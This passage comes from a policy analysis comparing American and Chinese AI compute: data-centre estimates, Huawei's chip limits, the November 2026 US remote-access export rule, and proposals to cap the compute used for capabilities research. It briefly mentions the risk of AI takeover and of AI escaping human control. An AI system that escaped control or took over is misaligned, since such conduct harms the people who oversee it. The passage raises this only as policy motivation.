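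| Automated research, copying no faster | 3 months | 3 times | 3.4 times |
| Automated research, copying speeds up too | 1 month | 3 times | 1.9 times |
| Automated research, leader keeps its methods and best models private | 6 months | None | 24 times |

Automation widens the gap unless copying methods speeds up about as much as inventing them. AI might well speed up copying. Kimi K3 was already at the frontier in writing kernels, the low-level code that makes AI chips run efficiently, so Moonshot can use its own model to get more out of scarce chips. But Claude Fable 5 failed to reproduce a published training method even when Epoch AI gave it the paper, and a lab that copies a method still needs chips to test it and train a new model.

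The last row may be the most realistic if AI research becomes very valuable. A laboratory that profits from using its best model internally has less reason to sell access to it, and rivals cannot distil the model without querying it. If AIs ran the research, employees would also have less knowledge to take to another company.

A lag in months would be a misleading measure during such a speed-up. If effective compute grew a hundredfold a year instead of tenfold, the leaders would have 3.2 times the effective compute of a laboratory three months behind, instead of 1.8 times. Chinese laboratories could stay three months behind while the gap in model capabilities kept growing.

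## Horinger and Colossus 2: whether chips or electricity run short first

Compute requires both chips and electricity, and the United States and China differ in how short they are of each. According to *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), China is ahead in energy, while the G7 countries and their partners dominate semiconductors. Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one of China's largest AI data centres but has only about 7% of the compute of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, which Anthropic also uses.

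### Estimating compute from satellite images

Almost all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, so a building's cooling equipment shows roughly how much power its computers can draw. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) describes how Epoch AI measured the cooling units at Horinger in satellite images. Epoch AI left out one of the site's three zones because its buildings had too few cooling towers for powerful AI chips. The other two zones have four finished buildings, which have enough cooling for 286 megawatts (MW) of computing equipment. Blurred colours around the fans and vapour above the towers suggest that three of these buildings are running.

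Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* assumes that 76% of the racks are in use, the rate reported for the surrounding district, which leaves 170 MW in the three working buildings. Epoch AI used Huawei's sales over time, allowing four months between sale and installation, to estimate that these buildings contain about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older 910Bs. Together the chips can do as much computation as 81,000 Nvidia H100s, the usual unit of comparison.

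The figures for Colossus 2 are firmer because SpaceX's stock market filing lists the site's roughly 440,000 processors and the power they use. According to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, the cooling equipment and gas turbines on site are consistent with that filing.

| | Horinger | Colossus 2 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 113,000 | 440,000 | 3.9 |
| Compute per chip, in H100s | 0.72 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
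| Total compute, in H100s | 81,000 | 1,112,000 | 14 |
| Power for computing equipment | 170 MW | 946 MW | 5.6 |
| Power per chip | 1.5 kW | 2.15 kW | 1.4 |
| Compute per MW, in H100s | 476 | 1,175 | 2.5 |

Colossus 2 has nearly four times as many chips as Horinger, and each does 3.5 times as much computation while drawing 1.4 times the power. Epoch AI's 90% confidence interval for Horinger's computing capacity is 36,000 to 141,000 H100 equivalents, so Horinger could have from 3% to 13% of Colossus 2's capacity.

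The comparison alone can't show that chips limited Horinger. Epoch AI inferred the number of chips from the cooling, so it would have estimated a small number at any small site, whatever the reason for its size. The evidence that chips run short first in China comes from Huawei's production.

### Turning power into compute

The compute a site can actually use is

usable compute = (site power ÷ overhead) × computation per watt × share of time in use.

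Overhead is the total power a site draws divided by the power that reaches its computers. Most of the power that doesn't reach the computers goes to cooling. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* assumes that the share of time in use is 80% for a cluster that trains models and 55% for chips that serve users. The table applies the formula to two imaginary sites with equal power, using an overhead of 1.25 and the 80% training figure for both.

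| | Site with Horinger's chips | Site with Colossus 2's chips |
|---|---|---|
| Site power | 1,000 MW | 1,000 MW |
| Power for computing equipment | 800 MW | 800 MW |
| Chips it can run | 532,000 | 372,000 |
| Installed compute, in H100s | 381,000 | 940,000 |
| Usable compute, in H100s | 305,000 | 752,000 |

If weaker software kept the Huawei chips busy only 60% of the time, the gap would grow from 2.5-fold to 3.3-fold. Even among American sites, the one with the most power doesn't have the most compute. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* ranks Anthropic and Amazon's New Carlisle site first, at 1,037 MW, but Colossus 2 has more compute.

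A country with plenty of electricity can make up for inefficient chips by running more of them. With 2,470 MW, the Huawei site would match the Nvidia one, but it would need 1.3 million chips. Huawei had sold only 907,000 910Cs by the end of March 2026. The formula holds only if a site has enough chips to use all its power. Otherwise, its installed compute is the number of chips times the computation each can do, and more electricity doesn't increase it.

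### Why Huawei runs out of chips first

Epoch AI expects Huawei to make about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 H100s. Colossus 2 alone has more compute than that. Nvidia will make about 5.9 million chips, equivalent to 23 million H100s.

Huawei's whole output for the year would need only 2.3 to 2.7 gigawatts (GW) before cooling, at the 1.5 to 1.8 kW per chip that Epoch AI's figures for Horinger imply. A single campus could supply much of this. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times, in *Envision, DeepSeek’s Ulanqab pivot taps China’s energy strengths, natl plan* (2026), reports that the energy company Envision has opened a data centre in Ulanqab, also in Inner Mongolia, with a planned capacity of 2 GW. That capacity is only planned, but China would need to complete very few such projects to run every chip Huawei makes in the year.

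High-bandwidth memory currently limits Huawei's production. It consists of stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese manufacturers can supply enough for about 240,000 of Huawei's new Ascend 950DT chips in 2026. Huawei reaches 1.5 million chips by using slower memory in half of them and drawing on smuggled memory and a foreign stockpile, which will probably run out this year. With Chinese high-bandwidth memory alone, Huawei's output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's until 2028.

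By then memory should be less scarce, and the weakness of each chip will matter more. Export controls keep the most advanced chipmaking machines out of China, so Huawei's manufacturer, SMIC, fits only about half as many transistors into the same area as Nvidia's manufacturer, TSMC. Huawei also made the 950's processor smaller than the 910C's, probably so that fewer would come out defective. As a result, Horinger may become less energy-efficient. Epoch AI projects that a new building filled with 950DTs will add the equivalent of 37,000 H100s on 135 MW in early 2028, or about 270 per MW, compared with 476 now.

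Huawei's customers already want more chips than it can make. *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026) reports that the company has put off selling its AI chips worldwide. *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (TechNode, 2026) describes plans for a single data centre with at least 160,000 of Huawei's 950DT chips. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei can make only about twice that many in 2026. The data centre would provide about as much compute as Horinger has today.

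### Serving users on Huawei's chips

On December 1, 2026, DeepSeek said that Huawei's Ascend 950 hardware was already handling substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model. TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) gives figures from two hours of operation. Requests averaged about 98,000 tokens, the median wait for the first token of an answer was 277 milliseconds, and each answer then appeared at about 138 tokens per second. These speeds are good, but the chips did less work than the request length suggests because the system had already stored most of the input from earlier requests.

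DeepSeek also said that each chip earned 118 yuan (about $16) an hour at off-peak prices (连, 2026, *DeepSeek开源生产级昇腾推理代码*). At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, electricity for the chip and its cooling would cost about 20 cents an hour. DeepSeek would therefore still want more chips even if electricity cost ten times as much.

Serving users is easier than frontier training because requests are independent. A small group of chips can answer a request without waiting for the rest of the data centre, and if a chip fails, the operator can send its requests elsewhere. In a frontier training run, tens of thousands of chips work on the same model and must combine their results after every step. Chips sit idle while data crosses the network, and one faulty chip can interrupt the whole run.

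DeepSeek ran into this difference when it tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips. It could not complete a run even with Huawei's engineers on site, and it went back to Nvidia. A Huawei-led team has since carried out the later stages of training on a DeepSeek model with 1.6 trillion parameters, but Tom's Hardware points out that pre-training a frontier model is more demanding. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines Meituan's claim that it trained LongCat-2.0 on a cluster of 50,000 Chinese chips.

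Epoch AI considers Huawei's software years behind Nvidia's, but Shan and Patel (2026), in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, call it mature and expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on Huawei by 2028, or even 2027. Better software would keep Huawei's chips busy more of the time but would not increase the number of chips it has.

Chips that are only good for serving models can still help with research. An AI that does research runs the same way as one that answers users, so a Chinese laboratory could run its AI researchers on Ascend chips and keep its Nvidia chips for experiments and training. This division becomes more useful as AI does more of the research.

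### Where electricity holds back American sites

At Colossus 2's 2.15 kW per chip, Nvidia's output for 2026 needs about 13 GW before cooling, roughly five times as much as Huawei's. Not all of these chips will go to the United States, but the American grid already struggles to keep up with demand. *A 'mismatch in timing'* (Arshad, 2026) cites an analysis by the insurance broker Howden, which found that the power going to data centres has grown by 19% a year since 2000 and grid capacity by 2%. An insurance specialist quoted in the article expects 50% to 60% of data centre projects to miss their planned dates.

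Connecting to the grid can take up to a decade, so developers build their own gas plants. By October 2026 they had announced plants totaling more than 115 GW, according to Newsroom America's *Data center developers plan more than 100 off-grid gas plants* (2026), but only 4.9 GW was operating and 15.8 GW was under construction. Thomas (2026), in *Data Center Developers Have Announced More Than 100 GW*, adds that operating capacity had nearly doubled since June and that Anthropic had become one of the largest buyers.

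Developers began clearing the land for Colossus 2 in February 2025, and by June 2026 the site had 946 MW of computing equipment, powered partly by gas turbines just across the state border in Mississippi. Horinger took nearly three years to reach 170 MW, even though China has plenty of electricity.

Private power usually costs more than grid power, but the difference is small compared with the cost of chips and buildings. Epoch AI puts the capital cost of Colossus 2 at $35.8 billion, or about $7 billion a year over five years. At $100 per megawatt-hour, electricity for its computers would cost about $0.8 billion a year. Doubling that price would raise the total annual cost by only a tenth, and leaving the site idle for a year would waste far more than that increase.

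Money doesn't remove every obstacle, however. In April 2026 the civil rights organisation NAACP and two environmental groups sued over the turbines, alleging that Colossus's developer, xAI, was running them without permits. In May, Cleanview, which tracks such plants, counted 59 turbines in satellite images. When the NAACP asked a court to shut them down, xAI replied that its data centres "cannot currently function" without them.

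Local and state politics can also stop a site. In November, voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. *Data center slowdown would raise risks for utility investments* (Wilden, 2026) reports an estimate that the elections put 191 GW of planned capacity at new risk, mostly in Texas, Ohio and Georgia. Texas had already paused new connections in August, after its governor, Greg Abbott, ordered an audit of the projects waiting to connect. *Texas data center pause puts 20% of US pipeline at risk* (Walton, 2026) reports that BloombergNEF analysts thought this could delay a fifth of all planned American capacity. The state's grid operator expected to finish the audit by December, according to DCD's *Abbott halts new Texas data center permits pending ERCOT audit*.

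These totals exaggerate the shortage of electricity. The Texas queue alone held an estimated 474 GW of requests (Walton 2026, *Facing an estimated 474 GW of interconnection requests, Texas hits pause*). At its 2026 rate of production, Nvidia would need more than 30 years to make enough chips to use that much power, so most of the requests can't come from projects with chips on order. Meanwhile, Epoch AI finds that the record for compute at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Scarce electricity delays many American projects and makes them more expensive, but so far it hasn't stopped the best-funded laboratories from building very large ones.

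### Who controls the scarce part

In China, those who control the supply of chips have the most influence over AI progress. Huawei decides which customers get them, but its output depends on Chinese memory makers, on SMIC, and on the foreign governments that restrict sales of memory and chipmaking machines. Utilities and local governments have much less influence because power is easier to find than chips. At Horinger, villages were cleared to make room for the data centres.

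In the United States, Nvidia and its suppliers determine how many chips there are, while utilities, state governments, county boards and courts decide where and how soon developers can switch them on. Even Nvidia is reducing the memory in next year's flagship chip because memory is short. If a county blocks a site, the developer can try another county, but moving doesn't help a company that can't get chips. A laboratory that lacks power can also rent compute that already has it, as Anthropic does at Colossus 2.

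New chips can also ease a shortage of electricity. Nvidia claims that Rubin, its latest design, delivers 5.4 times the performance per megawatt of the previous generation, which Colossus 2 uses. If so, a laboratory that couldn't get a larger grid connection could get about five times the compute from the same power by replacing its old chips.

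## The US chip rule of November 2026 and what a lead in compute would buy

A government that controls chips can hold a rival back only if the rival can't make them itself or rent them elsewhere. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted China's access to advanced chips and to the machines that make them. In November 2026 it extended the restrictions to chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries.

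### The gap in the earlier controls

Since November 2023, exporters have needed a US licence to send advanced chips to any company with headquarters in China, even if the chips go to a subsidiary outside China, as the law firm Greenberg Traurig explains. But a data centre company in Malaysia, for example, could buy the same chips and rent them to a Chinese developer, which would use them over the internet.

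The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that licenses exports, moved to close this gap with a rule that took effect on November 19. BIS (2026) says the rule aims to bring remote access into line with existing controls on physical shipments. The rule is "interim final", so it already applies, but the public can comment on it until January 19, 2027.

The rule regulates the chips, not the rental itself. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that anyone exporting or transferring advanced chips, anywhere in the world, now needs a licence if they know a data centre will use them to provide "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo. The requirement also covers owners who bought chips for another purpose and later make them available to Chinese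 customers. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a licence.

Compute counts as significant above 12 million units of total processing performance. A chip's score is its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works with. An Nvidia H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is about 760 H100s. The cluster that trained Kimi K3 was about 26 times as large. Data centres that share work over a network count as one, so an operator can't avoid the rule by splitting a large cluster between connected buildings. Small, unconnected clusters remain legal to rent out, and are good enough for small experiments and for serving users, but not for frontier training.

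The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because BIS considers them likely routes for diverting chips to China. Buyers headquartered in the United States are exempt, though the exporter has to report the sale. Another part of the rule makes it harder for Chinese chip designers to have advanced chips made in foreign factories.

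Chinese companies have other ways to get American chips. Under a January 2026 rule, exporters can apply for licences to sell some chips, including Nvidia's H200, directly to China. BIS's conditions include independent testing of every shipment and a list of remote users in China and other restricted countries. According to AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China*, the H200 has about 32% more processing power than Huawei's 910C and 50% more memory bandwidth. Smugglers also move chips through shell companies, and City Journal reports that BIS has just 12 export control officers worldwide to stop them, including two for China.

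### How far controls could widen the gap

Two weeks after the rule took effect, Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* compared two directions US policy could take. In the looser scenario, President Trump makes deals with Beijing, and Chinese companies rent American compute through large US cloud companies. In the stricter one, the government and Congress enforce the limits on remote access, stop smuggling and withdraw the H200 licences. Rhodium estimates the ratio between the compute the United States would have and the compute Chinese companies could use.

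| | 2027 | 2030, if Chinese chip production grows slowly | 2030, if it grows fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looser controls | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| Strict controls | 12 | 17 | 5 |

Rhodium expects strict controls to double the ratio in 2027, from 6 to 12, because Chinese factories can't replace the lost American chips that quickly. By 2030 those factories will have had three more years to expand, and how well they do will matter as much as US policy.

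This is easier to see with the ratios turned round, so that Chinese compute is a percentage of American compute.

| | 2027 | 2030, slow growth | 2030, fast growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looser controls | 14% | 20% | 33% |
| Strict controls | 8% | 6% | 20% |

Fast growth in Chinese production adds 13 or 14 percentage points to China's total compute by 2030 under either policy. Looser controls add the same amount, whether or not production grows fast. But fast growth more than triples the total under strict controls, because China then has so little foreign compute that its own chips make up most of the total, and raises it by only two thirds under looser controls.

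Rhodium thinks the most likely outcome lies between the two scenarios. Fear of Chinese retaliation and changes in who has influence at the White House will probably keep the United States from committing fully to either. Both scenarios assume that the government stops smuggling and unregulated rental. If it doesn't, the US lead could be smaller than in either scenario.

### From compute to research speed

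Parrack's *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Forethought, 2026) estimates what such a lead is worth and puts the US advantage in compute at about nine to one. Other estimates vary widely, partly because they count different things. CSIS put the ratio at about three for the end of 2025. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) gave the United States 77% of total capacity and China 12%, a ratio of about six. Freedom Frequency's *America and China* gives a ratio of seven, and Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* gives ten.

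A single US laboratory has a smaller advantage than the country as a whole. Parrack estimates that a leading one has about 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart, and that this makes its research perhaps 1.9 times as fast if their models are equally capable. The speed-up is smaller than the advantage in compute because of the parallelisation penalty, λ:

ratio of research speeds = (ratio of compute)^λ,

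so Parrack's two figures imply a λ of ln 1.9 / ln 3.5, or about 0.51. Davidson and Houlden used 0.6. The table also shows the result for a much lower and a much higher value. The lead is the time the slower laboratory would need to reach the point the faster one had reached after a year, if they started level, worked at a steady pace and copied nothing from each other.

| λ | Research speed with 3.5 times the compute | Lead after one year | Research speed with nine times the compute |
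|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.5 times | 5 months | 1.9 times |
| 0.51 | 1.9 times | 11 months | 3.1 times |
| 0.8 | 2.7 times | 21 months | 5.8 times |

The last column would apply if each country ran all its research as one project. A lab with 3.5 times its rival's compute gains almost half a year on that rival every year even if λ is 0.3, and nearly two years if λ is 0.8.

These figures apply to a laboratory whose AI does all the research. The gap is smaller while people still do some of the work and competing laboratories have equally good staff. In that case, with σ at 1 and equal weights, 3.5 times the compute gives only 1.9 times the research input before any parallelisation penalty, and about 1.4 times the speed with a λ of 0.51.

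### From compute to AI workers

Chips that aren't doing research can run AI workers in the rest of the economy or the military. Most of these workers can do their jobs independently, so nine times the compute gives about nine times as many workers, whatever the value of λ. Parrack argues that this would let the United States assign several AI defenders to every AI attacker China fielded and still have more workers than China everywhere else.

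He regards nine as roughly a minimum. Suppose China has 1 unit of compute, the United States has 9, and each uses 0.5 for research. China then has 0.5 left for AI workers and the United States has 8.5, which is 17 times as much. This assumes that all US laboratories together use only as much compute for research as China does. If four of them each matched China's research compute, the ratio would fall to 14. Each would also need an eighteenth of all American compute, which could be a large part of what one company has.

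Counting workers also assumes that American and Chinese AI workers are equally good and that all American compute is available for American purposes, although US companies serve customers worldwide. Still, an advantage in AI workers is more certain than one in research speed because it doesn't depend on λ.

Combining Parrack's method with Rhodium's ratios gives a rough estimate of the value of strict controls. In 2027, for example, strict controls raise the US advantage from 7 to 12, a factor of 1.7. The table assumes that both countries keep dividing their compute between research and other uses in the same way.

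| | Gain in AI workers, relative to China | Gain in research speed, λ = 0.3 | λ = 0.51 | λ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 1.7 times | 1.2 times | 1.3 times | 1.5 times |
| 2030, fast Chinese growth | 1.7 times | 1.2 times | 1.3 times | 1.5 times |
| 2030, slow Chinese growth | 3.4 times | 1.4 times | 1.9 times | 2.7 times |

In the first two cases, strict controls make American research about 30% faster relative to Chinese research at Parrack's implied λ. That gain is useful but far from decisive within a year or two, unless relative speed matters at exactly the moment one side automates its research. The gain in AI workers is larger in every case.

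### How the advantage could fail

Parrack considers what would happen if China pooled its compute and the United States couldn't, if export controls failed after the United States had slowed down, or if the United States accidentally lost its lead.

If China pooled its compute in one laboratory, the national ratio would be misleading. CSIS argues that China needs only to concentrate enough compute this way, not to match the American total, and that it already has enough chips to match a training run on about 100,000 of them. At a nine-to-one ratio, a US laboratory would need more than a ninth of all American compute to stay ahead of a completely pooled China. Complete pooling is an extreme assumption, because China would have to stop serving users and running other companies' models. Pooling also becomes less useful if CSIS is right that training a single frontier model will take millions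 of chips by 2030. US companies might find it hard to respond by pooling their own compute, since Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that even coordinating on safety raises legal problems that require government help.

Failed controls would do more damage. If the ratio of US to Chinese compute fell from nine to three, Rhodium's lowest figure, and a leading US laboratory's advantage shrank in proportion, the laboratory would have only about 1.2 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart. At a λ of 0.51, its research would be less than 10% faster, so it could slow down very little for safety without losing its advantage. The United States would still have three times as many AI workers as China.

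The US could regain a lost lead in models as long as it kept its lead in chips. A US laboratory that fell three months behind and then returned to full speed could catch up in a little over three months if its research was 1.9 times as fast as its Chinese rival's, or in almost seven months if λ was 0.3. This assumes that both sides' AI researchers are equally productive. If the Chinese laboratory had started a software explosion first, a larger stock of chips might come too late to help.

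Parrack proposes keeping American R&D compute at, for instance, twice China's level to avoid falling behind. A laboratory that did this with 3.5 times its rival's compute would use 57% of the compute it could devote to research and still work about 1.4 times as fast as the rival. The rest could go to safety and security. Parrack considers security essential because a rival that steals a model's weights or the ideas behind it can erase much of a lead very quickly, and slowing down would give laboratories time to protect themselves.

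### Tight controls or a dependent China

Amodei, whose company competes with Chinese laboratories, wants the United States to protect its lead and use some of it to slow down. He thinks an extra year or two of safety work before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong. But he insists that authoritarian states must not build such AI first. In his plan, companies in democracies slow down together while their governments keep export controls in place and try to reach agreements with China.

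Rhodium connects these aims through the view that the United States has a limited time to use its compute advantage before AI systems can build their successors without human help, and that it can risk slowing down only if China does too. Anthropic expects that without tighter controls, Chinese companies could reach the frontier by 2028. It also thinks a secure American lead would make China more willing to cooperate on safety. The Hudson Institute thinks compute will probably decide the competition because frontier AI increasingly benefits from scale.

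Jensen Huang, who resigned from Nvidia in November at its board's request, has argued against tighter controls. Rhodium says he and others who oppose them see AI that improves AI as another normal step in the technology's development. They believe controls would push China to become self-sufficient sooner, while selling it compute would keep it dependent on American companies. Nvidia earns money from selling chips, so Huang had an interest in this argument, as Amodei has in his.

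The disagreement is largely about timing. If automated research gives the leader a decisive advantage in 2027 or 2028, Rhodium's ratio of 12 under strict controls is clearly better for the United States than 7. If the effects of automation unfold gradually over a decade, how much compute each country has from 2030 on matters more.

The other question is whether controls cause Chinese production to grow. The most favourable case for Huang that Rhodium's figures allow is that production grows fast under strict controls and slowly without them. The ratio in 2030 is then 5 under both policies, so by that measure the United States gains nothing by giving up its sales to China. In every other combination, strict controls leave the United States further ahead in 2030. Huang's argument that controls backfire would require Chinese production to outgrow Rhodium's optimistic scenario, or the harm to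 appear after 2030.

American sales may also fail to keep China dependent. Huawei is short of memory and chipmaking machines, not customers, so extra demand would not produce many more chips in the next year or two. Rhodium also points out that Beijing already gives up some American chips to encourage its own industry. Over a longer period, though, Chinese chipmakers have a stronger reason to build new factories if they can count on a protected market.

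Some critics reject the idea of a race that one side can win. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but argues that the danger of a Chinese lead has been asserted more than demonstrated. He asks how a small advantage in models would lead to military domination, and why manufacturing, energy and alliances would matter so little. He also asks why anyone assumes the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to make those things irrelevant. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* traces the American controls partly to a belief that whoever first builds something like human-level AI wins, and treats that belief as a cause of the rivalry.

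The effect of an American slowdown on China is also uncertain. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect it to slow China too, because Chinese companies would have weaker models to distil and fewer good ideas to steal. On LessWrong, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) therefore object to judging the risk by how many months behind Chinese models are today. They would distinguish between capability that comes from China's own compute, talent and data and capability that comes from American models and smuggled chips. If the American share is large, China would struggle to overtake a slower United States, but if it is small, a lead of a few months would soon disappear.

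### Limits on R&D compute

If more compute speeds up research, limiting compute should slow it down. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that each frontier company use at most 15% of its compute to make AI more capable, leaving the rest for serving customers or safety research. They roughly estimate that this cap, if it started in January 2027, would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. They don't think that would be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use the year to agree on something more lasting.

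In their example, a company without a cap uses 64% of its compute for capabilities research. Capping that share at 15% would reduce its research speed by about half if λ is 0.51, by a third if λ is 0.3 and by more than two thirds if λ is 0.8. A higher λ therefore makes the cap more effective, but a country that adopts one would also fall behind faster if its rivals don't.

Suppose an American laboratory has 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese laboratory that uses 64% of its compute for capabilities research. The American laboratory could match its rival's research compute by using 64/3.5, or about 18%, of its own. A 15% cap is slightly below that, and with equally good models its research would be about 10% slower. If strict controls doubled its advantage to 7, as Rhodium expects them to double the national one, it would need only about 9% to match the rival, so it could obey the cap and still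 be faster. This arithmetic supports Amodei's view that tight controls make it easier for the United States to slow down. It also suggests that under a somewhat higher cap, such as 20%, the laboratory could keep up without any further advantage.

A cap works only if outsiders can check it. Larsen and Dean want companies to log every job that runs on their chips, classify it by whether it helps make AI more capable, and publish the totals after an independent audit. Work that improves both safety and capability would count as capabilities research, because companies could otherwise relabel their experiments as safety work. A company could also hide jobs or record them falsely. In the fuller version of their proposal, Dean and Larsen (2026) argue that robust auditing could keep the error to about 6% even if companies tried hard to cheat. If the 6% is a share of all a company's compute, a company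 that reported using 15% on capabilities research could be using 21%, which would make its research about a fifth faster than the cap allows.

Even with perfect audits, a fixed 15% cap would limit research less over time. Companies keep buying chips, so 15% of their compute could soon exceed what they use for research today. If a company's total compute quadrupled in a year, for example, 15% of the new total would equal 60% of the old one. Better software would also get more research out of each chip. The cap would have to fall every year to hold research at a steady pace.

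Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, questions whether the compute for safety should come from capabilities research at all. In his economic model, a laboratory can also take it from customers. Doing so early lowers the chance of a catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the initial danger is smaller. The best rule he tested that also cut capabilities research lowered the chance by at most one more percentage point. Larsen and Dean's example instead raises the customers' share of compute from 19% to 51%. But the regulator in Gan's model has to meet a deadline for every new capability, which rules out the long delays that Larsen and Dean hope for. His percentages also depend on how much safety research reduces the danger, which nobody knows.

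In addition to a limit on compute, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes legislation that would set speed limits to prevent fully self-improving AI and require risk assessments, testing and outside evaluators who work inside the companies. Those evaluators could also check how a company uses its chips.

### Who gains power at home

If compute decides who leads, officials who license chips can shape which companies and countries stay near the frontier. The November rule formally gives this power to BIS, but BIS said in its announcement that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed its release. Decisions about individual companies can also be open to lobbying. Rhodium cites reports that the Commerce Department paused an investigation of Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of supplying American compute to Chinese customers, after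 Nvidia's general counsel contacted BIS. The department added Megaspeed to its list of restricted companies on November 23, after the reports appeared.

Congress could take back some control. The American Action Forum describes several bills on chips and remote access, including the Remote Access Security Act and the Chip Security Act. Stricter rules written into law would leave officials less room to make exceptions, but would also be slower to change when chips improve.

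American cloud companies gain in both of Rhodium's policy scenarios. The exemption for buyers with US headquarters lets them bring chips into the five newly restricted countries without the licences their local competitors need. In the looser scenario, Chinese developers would also rent American compute mainly through these companies. The companies could then see how much each customer uses, and the US government could order them to cut off access.

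Chipmakers' prospects are more mixed. Strict controls cost Nvidia sales in China, but while chips are scarce, Nvidia still influences which of its other customers get them first. The laboratories with the most chips benefit from weaker foreign competition, and as their AI does more of the research, they depend less on employees who might object to how their employer uses it.

Government oversight of compute would give officials a check on these laboratories. *Import AI 473* (Clark, 2026) summarizes RAND's strategy for superintelligence, which includes building the government's ability to see what compute AI developers have at home and abroad. Officials would be able to use the same records to see whether a company is obeying a cap and to identify which company to pressure. *'Pace the Frontier,' They Say. But Who Sets the Pace?* (Hendrix, 2026) observes that much of the debate about slowing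 down is taking place inside the companies. They have an obvious interest in how any limit works.

If the limit lets every company use 15% of its compute for capabilities research, a company with ten times the chips of another still has ten times the research compute. It can also earn far more from the chips it has to use for customers. Limiting each company to the same fixed number of chips for research would narrow the gap between the largest laboratories and the smaller ones, so the largest have a reason to prefer a percentage.
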